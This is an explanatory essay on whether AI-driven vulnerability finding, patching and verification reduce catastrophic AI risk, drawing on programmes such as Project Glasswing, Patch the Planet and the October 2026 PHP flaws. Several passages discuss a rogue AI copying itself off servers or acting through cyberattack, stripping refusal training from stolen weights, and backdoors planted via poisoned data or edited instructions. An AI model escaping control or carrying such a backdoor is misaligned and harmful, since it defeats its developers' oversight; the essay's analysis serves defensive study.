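# Does AI-enabled cyberdefense reduce catastrophic AI risk, or only everyday security harms?

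## What are cyberdefense and catastrophic AI risk, and why are they linked?

Cyberdefense is the work of keeping intruders out of computer systems, detecting those who get in, and limiting the damage they do. In AI-enabled cyberdefense, AI models do part of this work. They search programs for flaws, write fixes, rewrite old code or prove new code correct, and monitor networks for signs of a break-in. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm far beyond that of ordinary accidents and crime.

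Most security work protects things like bank accounts, hospital records and company secrets, and has nothing to do with catastrophe. Cyberdefense is linked to catastrophic AI risk because advanced AI systems, power grids and waterworks run on the same sort of computers and software as everything else. A thief who wants a dangerous AI model may have to hack a laboratory to get it, and an AI system acting against its developer's wishes may have to hack its way onto other machines. More secure software might stop both. Some researchers therefore count fixing software as AI safety work, while others think it mostly reduces fraud and extortion, which is worth doing but is a different cause.

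### How an intrusion works, and where defences act

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. Suppose a program copies each incoming message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the message's length. An overlong message spills into the neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one can make the machine run the sender's commands. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so customers have no repair to install.

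An attacker usually begins by learning which programs the target runs and who works there. They then gain access through a software flaw or through a person, such as an employee who types a password into a fake login page (phishing). The first machine rarely holds what the attacker wants, so they collect more passwords and use more flaws to reach other machines. Finally, they may copy files, lock them for ransom, alter a program or switch off equipment.

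Each stage of an attack depends on the ones before it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models the attacker's overall chance of success by multiplying the chances of passing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. In a made-up example with four stages at 50% each, the attacker succeeds about 6% of the time. Halving the chance at any one stage halves the total, so defenders can do useful work at several points without being perfect at any of them.

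Defenders can act earliest by finding and repairing flaws before an attack. Google's OSS-Fuzz project, for example, continuously checks hundreds of important open-source programs. A patch, which is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, protects only the machines on which someone installs it. Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* lists the reasons patches often go uninstalled: staff forget that a system exists, its manufacturer has gone out of business, regulation slows changes to medical devices, or an update needs more testing than anyone has time for. The essay also cites a report in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that owners of vulnerable infrastructure leave most of the problems it detects unrepaired during the year it detects them.

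Patching fixes individual flaws, while rewriting code in a safer language rules out most memory mistakes of the kind described above, which older languages such as C and C++ allow. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a stated specification. The proof doesn't rule out mistakes in the specification itself, or stop someone from tricking or bribing an authorised user. From here on, "hardened software" means software with so few exploitable flaws that breaking in is very difficult or impossible.

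Detection and response deal with intruders who are already inside. Monitoring programs look for known malicious code or unusual behaviour, such as an accountant's login copying a database at three in the morning. Defenders can then cut off the machine, cancel the passwords and restore what the attacker changed. False alarms weaken this approach, and intruders also learn to look normal. The Center for AI Safety essay cites a US government finding that hackers in the Chinese campaign Volt Typhoon may have avoided using stolen credentials outside working hours to escape detection.

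Many intrusions involve no zero-day or other subtle flaw. In 2017 an application at the credit-reporting company Equifax was open to anyone who typed "admin" as both username and password. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which summarizes a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts, reports the participants' view that criminals and state hackers still relied mainly on phishing, stolen credentials and already known vulnerabilities, because these kept working. This is expert opinion, and AI hacking has advanced a good deal since the meeting.

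Cyberdefence can be general or targeted. General defence protects software users broadly, such as by fixing a flaw in a web browser. Targeted defence protects the few systems whose compromise could lead to catastrophe, such as power grids or the servers that hold an AI company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it). The same tools can serve both purposes, but the case for calling them AI safety may be much stronger when they are used for targeted defence.

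### How large is a catastrophe?

People who disagree about cyberdefense often have different sizes of disaster in mind. The lowest threshold in common use comes from the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, which sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, to which an advanced AI model materially contributes. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center used the same numbers for a study of AI-enabled terrorism in October 2026. Stephen Casper, one of the study's co-authors, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that frontier AI laws use such thresholds to define a "critical incident" or "critical risk". "Critical incident" is a good name for harm of this size because it reserves "catastrophe" for worse harm.

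Ordinary hacking has already caused damage on this scale. The Center for AI Safety essay cites an estimate that the 2017 NotPetya attack cost over $10 billion. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives $10 billion as a high estimate for WannaCry, another 2017 outbreak. Neither attack needed advanced AI, and the world recovered from both.

It also matters whether the billion dollars must come from one event. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, whereas cybercrime causes harm through many small ones. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cumulative cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At their central estimate, a rise in cybercrime of only 0.2% adds $1 billion, and they doubt that even much larger rises would be directly visible in the available data. Without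 the single-incident requirement, almost any help to fraudsters would therefore count as a catastrophe, and almost any decent spam filter would count as preventing one.

A much higher bar is damage of about $1 trillion a year, roughly one percent of world output. That is twice the central estimate for all cybercrime today and equals the top of the interval, so it matters whether the trillion means total or additional losses. For AI to add a trillion, cybercrime losses would have to triple from the central estimate. That increase equals the damage from a hundred WannaCry attacks a year, using the high estimate for WannaCry. In a July 2026 report summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, Matthew van der Merwe describes a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid as one that causes a blackout of roughly a week for around 100 million people, four orders of magnitude more disruption than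 any grid cyberattack so far.

Existential risk differs in kind from ordinary risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define it as a risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, most plainly through extinction. They describe ordinary risk as an interaction of the hazard, exposure to it and susceptibility to harm, divided by the ability to cope afterwards. If people lose control of a very capable AI system, they argue, the ability to cope may be zero, so no level of reliability is quite good enough. Raising the chance of avoiding such an event from 99% to 99.9% is still very valuable because it cuts the chance of permanent failure tenfold.

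Financial savings therefore don't reliably indicate how much a defence reduces existential risk. A defence that prevented $100 billion a year in fraud might not reduce that risk at all, and protecting one laboratory's servers might reduce it without saving a measurable amount of money.

### How cyberdefense entered AI safety

The link goes back to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for machine learning (ML), the technique behind modern AI. Three of its four areas concern the AI system itself: making it withstand attacks and surprises, monitoring it, and getting it to pursue what people want (alignment). The fourth covers the surroundings in which people build and run AI, and cyberdefense was the first item listed under it. An early version of the paper called this area "External Safety", but by 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika were calling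 it "Systemic Safety", which became the usual name.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues made a modest argument for linking cyberdefense to AI risk. AI systems run alongside traditional software, so an attacker who exploits that software can take control of the AI. Some models are unfit for wide release and need to be kept on secure computers. Machine learning might also make hacking cheaper, faster and possible for people without special skills, with power grids among the possible targets. Hendrycks and colleagues called the severity of this hacking threat speculative, and they noted that very little research applied deep learning to security.

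They were writing for academics and mostly kept existential risk in the background. In 2022 Hendrycks co-wrote a post for the Effective Altruism Forum, part of a series called Pragmatic AI Safety, that covered much the same research areas but emphasized existential risk. The post makes several arguments for cyberdefense that rest on rather different assumptions.

The simplest argument is about hijacking. Aligning an AI system achieves little if a person or another AI can hack it and change what it does. A second argument is about proliferation. Ordinary software flaws could let powerful models leak to whoever wants them, which the post considers worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. Both arguments concern a small number of valuable systems, so they support targeted defence most directly.

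Better defenses could also reduce catastrophic risk by making cyberwarfare less tempting. Large automated attacks on national infrastructure could raise tension between great powers, and states in conflict look for devastating weapons, including AI weapons. This argument has many steps, and each needs its own evidence. The last argument concerns a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The post argues that cyberattack is one of the fastest and most potent ways for such a system to act on the world, much more so than physical force. If that is right, almost any connected computer matters, which is the best argument for general defense. This is also the hardest case for defense, because the attacker is assumed to be much cleverer than the people who built the defenses.

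The post scored each research area out of three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Cyberdefense got two for importance and three for each of the others. Honest AI and power-averseness (training models not to seek more power than they need) each got three for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability, so cyberdefense was rated slightly less important and slightly more tractable than either. The post also includes criticisms of its cyberdefense rating, and the researcher Ozzie Gooen has objected to funding cyberdefense as AI safety.

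Four years later, the post's neglectedness score is its most outdated. The only reason given for it was that security researchers lacked computing power. Lukosiute and colleagues put worldwide cyberdefence spending at about $100 billion a year, and the experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting expected defenders to increasingly use AI to find and patch flaws. Most of that money pays for conventional security, and some areas may still be neglected, such as old industrial equipment or small utilities with no security staff, but a score of three out of three for the whole field is no longer believable.

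The post's tractability score of three has held up for the technical work but not for adoption. The post gave that score because the work was an application of machine learning and did not necessarily need new fundamental research. In her talk *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, the computer scientist Dawn Song described CyberGym, a test built from nearly 200 widely used open-source projects with over 1,500 known vulnerabilities. AI agents must find the known flaws, look for new ones and produce inputs that trigger them, and Song reported a drastic rise in their abilities within a year. The experts at the 2025 meeting blamed slow adoption less on the technology than on organisations, which face too many alerts, compliance rules and the cost of fitting new tools to old systems. A rating given today should score the technical work and adoption separately.

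The scores also rest on an outdated assumption that defensive tools can be kept separate from offensive ones. The post limited the field to "clearly defensive" tools, such as malware detectors, and excluded automated attackers even for testing. Yet the 2021 paper had already listed finding vulnerabilities among its research directions, and an input that triggers a flaw is the beginning of an exploit. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls AI a dual-use technology and judges that existing models can already help attackers. Much of the most impressive defensive work now depends on finding vulnerabilities, a skill the post's limits were meant to exclude.

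The post's importance rating of two is harder to call outdated, because it rested on a judgement rather than on the state of the art. The post argued that keeping powerful systems away from reckless people matters, but that those people may be able to develop such systems themselves. Any estimate of what cyberdefense achieves should account for that possibility.

### A test for any route to catastrophe

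A simple way to discipline the argument is to take one route to catastrophe at a time and multiply four numbers:

**risk removed = probability of the route × share of it that runs through software the defence covers × chance the defence stops the attacker × share of stopped attackers with no other way**

The form resembles the expected-harm model of Anterola and colleagues, which multiplies the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success. They present their own inputs as illustrative. The following example calls for even more caution because every number in it is invented.

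Suppose that, without further defence, there is a 4% chance over ten years that criminals will steal an AI model and use it to cause a critical incident. This probability is the first factor, and it is meaningful only with a stated threshold of severity. For an existential catastrophe caused by the same kind of theft, it might be a hundred times smaller.

Suppose half of these thefts would go through software that the defence covers. The other half might use a bribed employee or a supplier's system that the defence doesn't cover. The second factor is then 0.5. It would be zero for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, because nobody needs to break in.

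Suppose the defence stops 60% of the attempts made against it. This third factor has to reflect how the defence performs on real machines. An excellent patch that a laboratory installs three months late provides no protection during those three months.

Finally, suppose that 30% of the thieves whom the defence stops have no other way to get the same result. The rest switch to phishing, steal from a different laboratory or train their own model. Multiplying 4% by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 gives 0.36 percentage points, so the risk falls from 4% to 3.64%. That is a relative reduction of 9%, even though the defence stops most of the attacks it meets.

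The last factor is the easiest to forget. When an attacker can get in through either phishing or a software flaw, Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of access as one minus the product of the two methods' chances of failing. If each method works 40% of the time (invented again), the attacker gets in 64% of the time. Removing every software flaw lowers that only to 40%, even if the attacker puts no extra effort into phishing. The experts at the 2025 meeting expected that as AI helps defenders fix technical flaws, attackers would put more effort into deception and impersonation, where defences are much weaker. But some attackers have fewer alternatives. An AI system trying to copy itself off a locked-down server may have no employee it can fool, in which case the factor could be close to one.

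Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one of them lowers the whole estimate, however high the others are. Hardening every phone in the world, for example, does nothing about a route that never involves a phone. The formula also counts only benefits. If attackers get the same flaw-finding tool, the probability of the route may rise, and the estimate has to subtract that increase. The results for several routes can't simply be added together, since an attacker blocked on one route may switch to another.

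Hendrycks and Mazeika would object to the whole procedure. They think it is a mistake to demand that safety research show a direct link to a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems come from feedback, culture, competition and other diffuse causes that such a demand leaves out. The objection is fair, and it applies most strongly to the great-power strand, where better security might calm relations between states without stopping any identifiable attack. We can still list that effect as a separate route and admit that its probability is a guess. But the objection gives us no way to estimate that probability, and people could claim a diffuse benefit that nobody can estimate for almost any other good cause.

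## What can AI do for defenders, and what limits it?

AI has made software flaws much easier to find and somewhat easier to fix. People still do most of the checking, coordinating and installing, which became the slow steps in 2026. The number of flaws an AI company reports finding is therefore a poor measure of how much security has improved.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Defenders begin by searching code for vulnerabilities. They have long relied on fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. Language models can work more like a human reviewer, reading the code, guessing where it might go wrong and testing the guess. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated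 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

Models also speed up the older methods. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing lab in less than a day. They estimate this would ordinarily take at least several weeks.

Fuzzing is much less useful for finding logic bugs, where a program keeps running but breaks a rule it should follow, for example by letting one user open another's files. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its models on 21 such bugs that had already been found and fixed. The researchers gave a model the old code and counted a success when it produced an input that made the old and repaired versions behave differently. Claude Mythos 5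 found 11 of the 21 by reviewing the code and none by AI-assisted fuzzing. When the researchers also told it which rule the code was meant to obey, it found 20 by code review. Often nobody has written that rule down, so a maintainer's knowledge of the program is still very useful.

The same test gives an idea of how fast the models are improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, and the later Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the gain may come from memory, because newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code. But of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five.

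Someone then has to confirm that a reported flaw is real and decide how serious it is. Models are worse at this than at finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) follows 27 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found and that received CVEs (public vulnerability identifiers). The model had rated eight of them critical, but outside reviewers upheld only one of those ratings. In Temporal Server, for instance, the model described an attacker taking control of other users' workflows. The maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model that sees only source code can easily miss such facts about how people use a program.

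Poor reports from AI scanners waste maintainers' time. By November 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had judged 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low-severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). New flaws may be unusually hard to find in curl, but its maintainers still had to read the 19 reports they rejected.

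A model can draft a patch, but a maintainer has to decide whether it changes something that other programs depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that severe bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Fixes come faster when a company owns the code. Businesses using Anthropic's scanning tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the businesses repairing their own software, without having to wait for volunteers.

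Testing comes next, because a patch can fix a flaw but break something else. Trail of Bits has published tools that let AI agents check for such damage. Customers often test again, since no software maker can reproduce every customer's setup.

Releasing a patch requires coordination. By convention, the finder of a flaw keeps it private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if that period ends sooner, so that users have time to update. Thousands or millions of separate owners must then install the patch. AI seems to have changed installation least, and the earlier steps protect no one until the patch is installed.

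### What the large programmes have found and fixed

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better*, teams used language models to build systems that examined millions of lines of code for vulnerabilities to patch. A contest can test how well such systems find and fix vulnerabilities, but not whether an overworked maintainer will accept the patch or a customer will install it.

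Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses AI to find flaws in real software. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, and also used the model to scan open-source projects. In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Between April and July, they found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. There is no matching total for fixes, but Mozilla, which Anthropic lists among the model's outside testers, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150.

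The open-source scan is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a count for each stage. The table compares May counts from Help Net Security with November counts from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
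| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | not counted | not counted |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its totals in November. The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without an outside check, and some of these may be false alarms.

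Outsiders have been harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the early findings had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust numbers it wouldn't document. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck later found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard. The ledger shows a flaw's details only after a waiting period, which may explain some of the gap. Garrity also questions the 94% confirmation rate. His doubts have some basis, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix as confirmed findings.

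There are too few reviewers. In October Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic then launched a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects. They get the results sooner, but the work of sorting real flaws from false ones shifts to these volunteers.

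In June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits began Patch the Planet, in which a Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on a project, checks every AI finding by hand before a maintainer sees it, and writes patches as well as reports. The first week produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). By early November, the program had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, with 679 patches written and 472 accepted, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*.

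Maintainers had accepted patches for 23% of the issues in Patch the Planet, about twice the share in Glasswing's open-source scan. The programmes chose different projects and count findings differently, which may explain some of the gap. But the result is consistent with skilled labour being the main constraint, since Patch the Planet supplies more of it per flaw. Two-thirds of the issues in Patch the Planet still had no patch. The figures also track fixes only until a maintainer accepts them, so they don't show how many users are safer.

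Some evidence suggests that fixing individual flaws can frustrate real attackers. OpenAI describes a Firefox flaw that it found with GPT-5.5 and that Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers attack popular software. Five of the six registered Firefox entries withdrew, and nobody broke into the browser at the event. Those competitors had apparently depended on a single flaw, whereas a well-funded intelligence agency might keep several in reserve.

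### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 the bottleneck became a public emergency. The programming language PHP runs on about 70% of websites whose server language is known, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Two groups discovered that a stranger could take over a server running PHP: Calif, a security company using OpenAI models as part of Patch the Planet, and Wiz, Google's security firm. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, who researches formal verification at IIT Delhi, writes that people had raised the possibility of such attacks as early as 2004 but had never built a working one.

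The PHP team's *News Archive* (2026) explains the two flaws. In one, PHP runs out of memory while preparing the data for a web request, and its cleanup routine then treats the half-prepared data as valid. In the other, data from one request remains after PHP has freed the memory behind it, and the next request may use that data. On the most exposed type of server, an attack could succeed before any of the website's own code ran.

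The PHP Foundation had arranged with the companies that package PHP to release the patches together on 22 October. Its timeline, as told in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), shows how the plan fell apart:

- At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' identifiers began to circulate online.
- At 19:30 the PHP team gave public notice and brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October.
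- At about 20:00 Calif accidentally published a video of the attack working. It took the video down, but copies spread.
- At 07:41 on 21 October the security company Chainguard, which had received the patches in advance, published repaired software more than six hours early.

No one involved seems to have meant harm. A consultant who posted the identifiers apologised and said they hadn't known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive defended the early release, saying he had consulted other researchers and made the fix available to everyone, not just customers. The Foundation objected that the release let attackers study the fix while most users couldn't install it.

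An unrelated researcher also posted what they claimed were full details and two working attacks within hours of the first leak, though iTnews could not confirm that the attacks worked (*Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken*, 2026). The European Union's computer emergency team advised organisations that couldn't patch immediately to consider disconnecting their applications from public networks. The Hindustan Times reports that several European government websites went offline. Sundararajan cites a claim by Cloudflare's chief executive that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions afterwards, though far fewer may have succeeded.

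### Why announcing a fix starts a race

A patch shows attackers where to look. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program and see, for example, that the new one clears memory before using it again. They can then work out which input reaches that code and send it to machines still running the old version. Attackers can do this with the compiled program alone, without its source code, which is why Chainguard's early release mattered. Keeping the fix secret wouldn't solve the problem, because owners need to know that the update is urgent.

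AI shortens the time attackers need to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. In a test that Help Net Security describes, Anthropic gave its models known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked for working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other protections, and nobody has independently replicated it. Anthropic also turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into full control of a machine in under a day, for less than $2,000. The effort and skill needed to write exploits used to give some protection to owners who take a month to install patches, but that protection is shrinking.

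Attackers still don't exploit most published flaws. Of 442 CVEs that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic's work, it found only two that attackers had exploited. That count misses any attacks that nobody noticed, and some of the flaws are recent, so attackers may still exploit them. Even so, defenders only need to recognise the few flaws that matter, such as the ones in PHP, and patch those within hours, before attackers exploit them.

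Picking out the vulnerabilities that most need patching has become harder because there are so many. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos found. The count of published flaws measures how much work faces the people who install patches. It isn't a direct measure of danger, because most of these flaws existed before anyone reported them, and a patch is often ready when a flaw is published.

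In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that suggests hurried patching caused the outages. If so, these organisations had to choose between testing a patch properly, which would leave the flaw open for longer, and installing it quickly, which could break the system. A bad patch at a waterworks or in an air-traffic network might do more damage than most hackers would.

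Experts disagree about whether the surge of software flaws and patches will get worse. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in November that he saw signs that the number of patches had peaked. Jason Clinton, a security chief at Anthropic, warned the same month of a "vulnerability tsunami" in the coming months that would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Both could be right if the surge is ending for well-maintained projects such as Linux but still to come for other software. It should eventually ease wherever AI removes old flaws faster than programmers add new ones. OpenAI researchers reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome, three of which had been found and fixed within days of entering the code.

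### Removing many flaws at once

Defenders can avoid part of this race by making whole groups of flaws harmless, including the ones nobody has found. The simplest way is to stop strangers from reaching code they don't need. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 large open-source projects. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, anyone could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. The maintainers' fix put about 20% of the code out of reach of people who haven't logged in, so any undiscovered flaw in that part is now much less useful to an outsider.

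Translating old C code into a memory-safe language such as Rust would go further. Both PHP flaws were memory errors, and a safe language might well have prevented them. An AI model can draft a translation, but someone must verify that the new program behaves like the old one, including any quirks customers rely on. Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and look for differences. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI's coding agent Codex cut weeks or months of work to days by writing the connecting code for similar tests, which compared different implementations of the same protocol.

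Glasswing and Patch the Planet provide only indirect evidence about translation, since they mainly repair existing programs rather than rewrite them in another language. Translation also leaves logic bugs in place. Eight of the 21 bugs in Anthropic's logic-bug test came from image-png, a library already written in Rust.

Formal verification can cover more kinds of mistake, and AI has started to make it cheaper. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced results for 123 open-source libraries, described in RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Claude turned each library's existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points (places where other programs call a library) would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. When a bug made a proof fail,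 Claude could repair the code and prove the new version.

The project found hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, a combination that random testing is unlikely to try. The announcement gives less information about how many repairs the libraries' maintainers accepted or how many users installed them. The proofs also apply only to simple, single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, which most laptops and phones don't use. They show only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong or incomplete.

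Verifying software by hand takes experts years. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several start-ups, including &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, are building AI systems to verify software, and that &Truth and others hope to do it in hours or days. Someone still has to state what each program should do, which is much harder for a hospital records system than for a decompression library. Small, stable components that many programs share therefore look like the best early candidates for verification.

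### Catching intruders

The evidence that AI improves intrusion detection is weaker than the evidence that it finds flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is a single success chosen by the company that sells the model. It also involved ordinary fraud, so it doesn't show how well the model would do against a patient spy or a rogue AI.

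Detection is difficult partly because intruders adapt. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described how attackers evade earlier machine-learning systems. These systems learn patterns that distinguish malicious files or behaviour from normal ones, and attackers change their files or behaviour until they no longer match the malicious patterns. Developers can train a system to ignore patterns that are easy to fake, but many of those patterns are also useful, so the system then misses more undisguised attacks. CSET recommends using several different systems together, including some without machine learning. Newer models may handle the trade-off better, but only tests against attackers who know about the defence and try to evade it would show that.

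### Which systems get hardened first, and which last

Software tends to get hardened first when its maker has paid security staff, owns the code and can update customers' machines automatically. Browser makers meet all three conditions, and browsers account for some of the best results so far. Large banks can't update everything automatically, but they can afford to hire a thousand contractors.

Open-source projects run by volunteers benefit later, even when much richer organisations depend on them. Maintainers may get good AI-generated vulnerability reports for free but still lack the time to deal with them. Small organisations that use the software are in an even worse position, because many have nobody whose job is to install patches.

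Another incident that October showed the difference between automatic and manual updating. Someone sent browser makers a set of very weak encryption keys that an Indian company had issued. Browsers update their lists of untrusted keys automatically. Many Linux systems needed an active software update, and people had to fix some command-line tools on Macs by hand, the Hindustan Times reports.

Old software versions are among the last to get patches. The PHP flaws were thought to reach back to PHP 5, but only PHP 8 was due to receive official patches, according to TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact* (2026). A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, helped provide updates for older versions. Without people like him, owners of websites running those versions would have had to upgrade PHP during an emergency, and old websites often need changes before they can run on a newer version.

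Industrial equipment will probably be the last to be fixed. Anthropic now offers its least restricted models to a small group of organisations authorised to test power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers, and CNA reports that the company vets each one together with the US government. This should help them find flaws, but an operator may have to wait for a planned shutdown before changing a controller that runs a turbine or pump. If the manufacturer has closed, there may be nobody to write a patch, and the operator has to isolate the controller from other networks, replace it or live with the flaw.

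## Would it keep advanced AI models from being stolen or tampered with?

AI laboratories have security staff and control their own code, which makes their software easier to harden, but the best-funded hackers in the world may want their models. Hardened software would stop many criminals and make a state's spies work harder, but spies can also go through employees, buildings and suppliers. Someone who fails to steal a model may also be able to download a similar one a few months later.

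### What a thief gains

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the think tank RAND that much later work builds on, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), but many employees know it and the weights may reveal it.

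Theft also ends the developer's control over how people use the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can ban customers, watch for suspicious requests and block dangerous answers with separate filtering programs. It can't do any of this once a thief runs the stolen weights elsewhere, and it can't recall the copy. The stolen model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can train that away with far less computing power than the original training took.

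Criminals or terrorists could then use the model for attacks that its developer would have blocked. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting companies' internal models, names faster cyberattacks and new pandemics as possible results. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic accepted in its August 2026 risk report that its models may significantly help people trying to make novel biological or chemical weapons. The company judged that this help fell short of its danger threshold, which requires a model to substitute for scarce human experts.

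Stealing the weights is only the first step towards such an attack. RAND counts one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models, involving Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither caused a catastrophe, though those models could do much less than today's. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, worried more about later models, and said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that models might plausibly matter a great deal to national security within two years. By April 2026 Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, which supports his forecast.

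A theft could also intensify a race between companies or countries. Suppose a company is a year ahead of its rivals and spends part of that year on safety testing. If a rival steals its weights, the lead disappears, and the company may feel forced to cut the testing. The rival can also use the stolen model to design its successor. A faster race could add to existential risk, because hurried developers might lose control of a very capable system. This risk is harder to estimate than misuse because it depends on how executives and governments would react to a theft that hasn't yet happened.

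### Tampering with a model

Some intruders may want to change a model rather than copy it. They could replace its weights with a version that has a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until its input contains a certain phrase or date. They could add examples to the training data so that the developer unknowingly trains in a backdoor. Or they could edit the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. A tampered model that writes code for thousands of businesses might plant a hidden flaw whenever it works on software for power stations.

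These changes call for different defences. A company can detect replaced weights by regularly comparing the file with a trusted fingerprint of the original. That check can't catch a backdoor introduced through poisoned training data, because the original weights already contain it. Standing instructions are short enough for a person to read, so the main danger is that nobody checks them again once they are in place.

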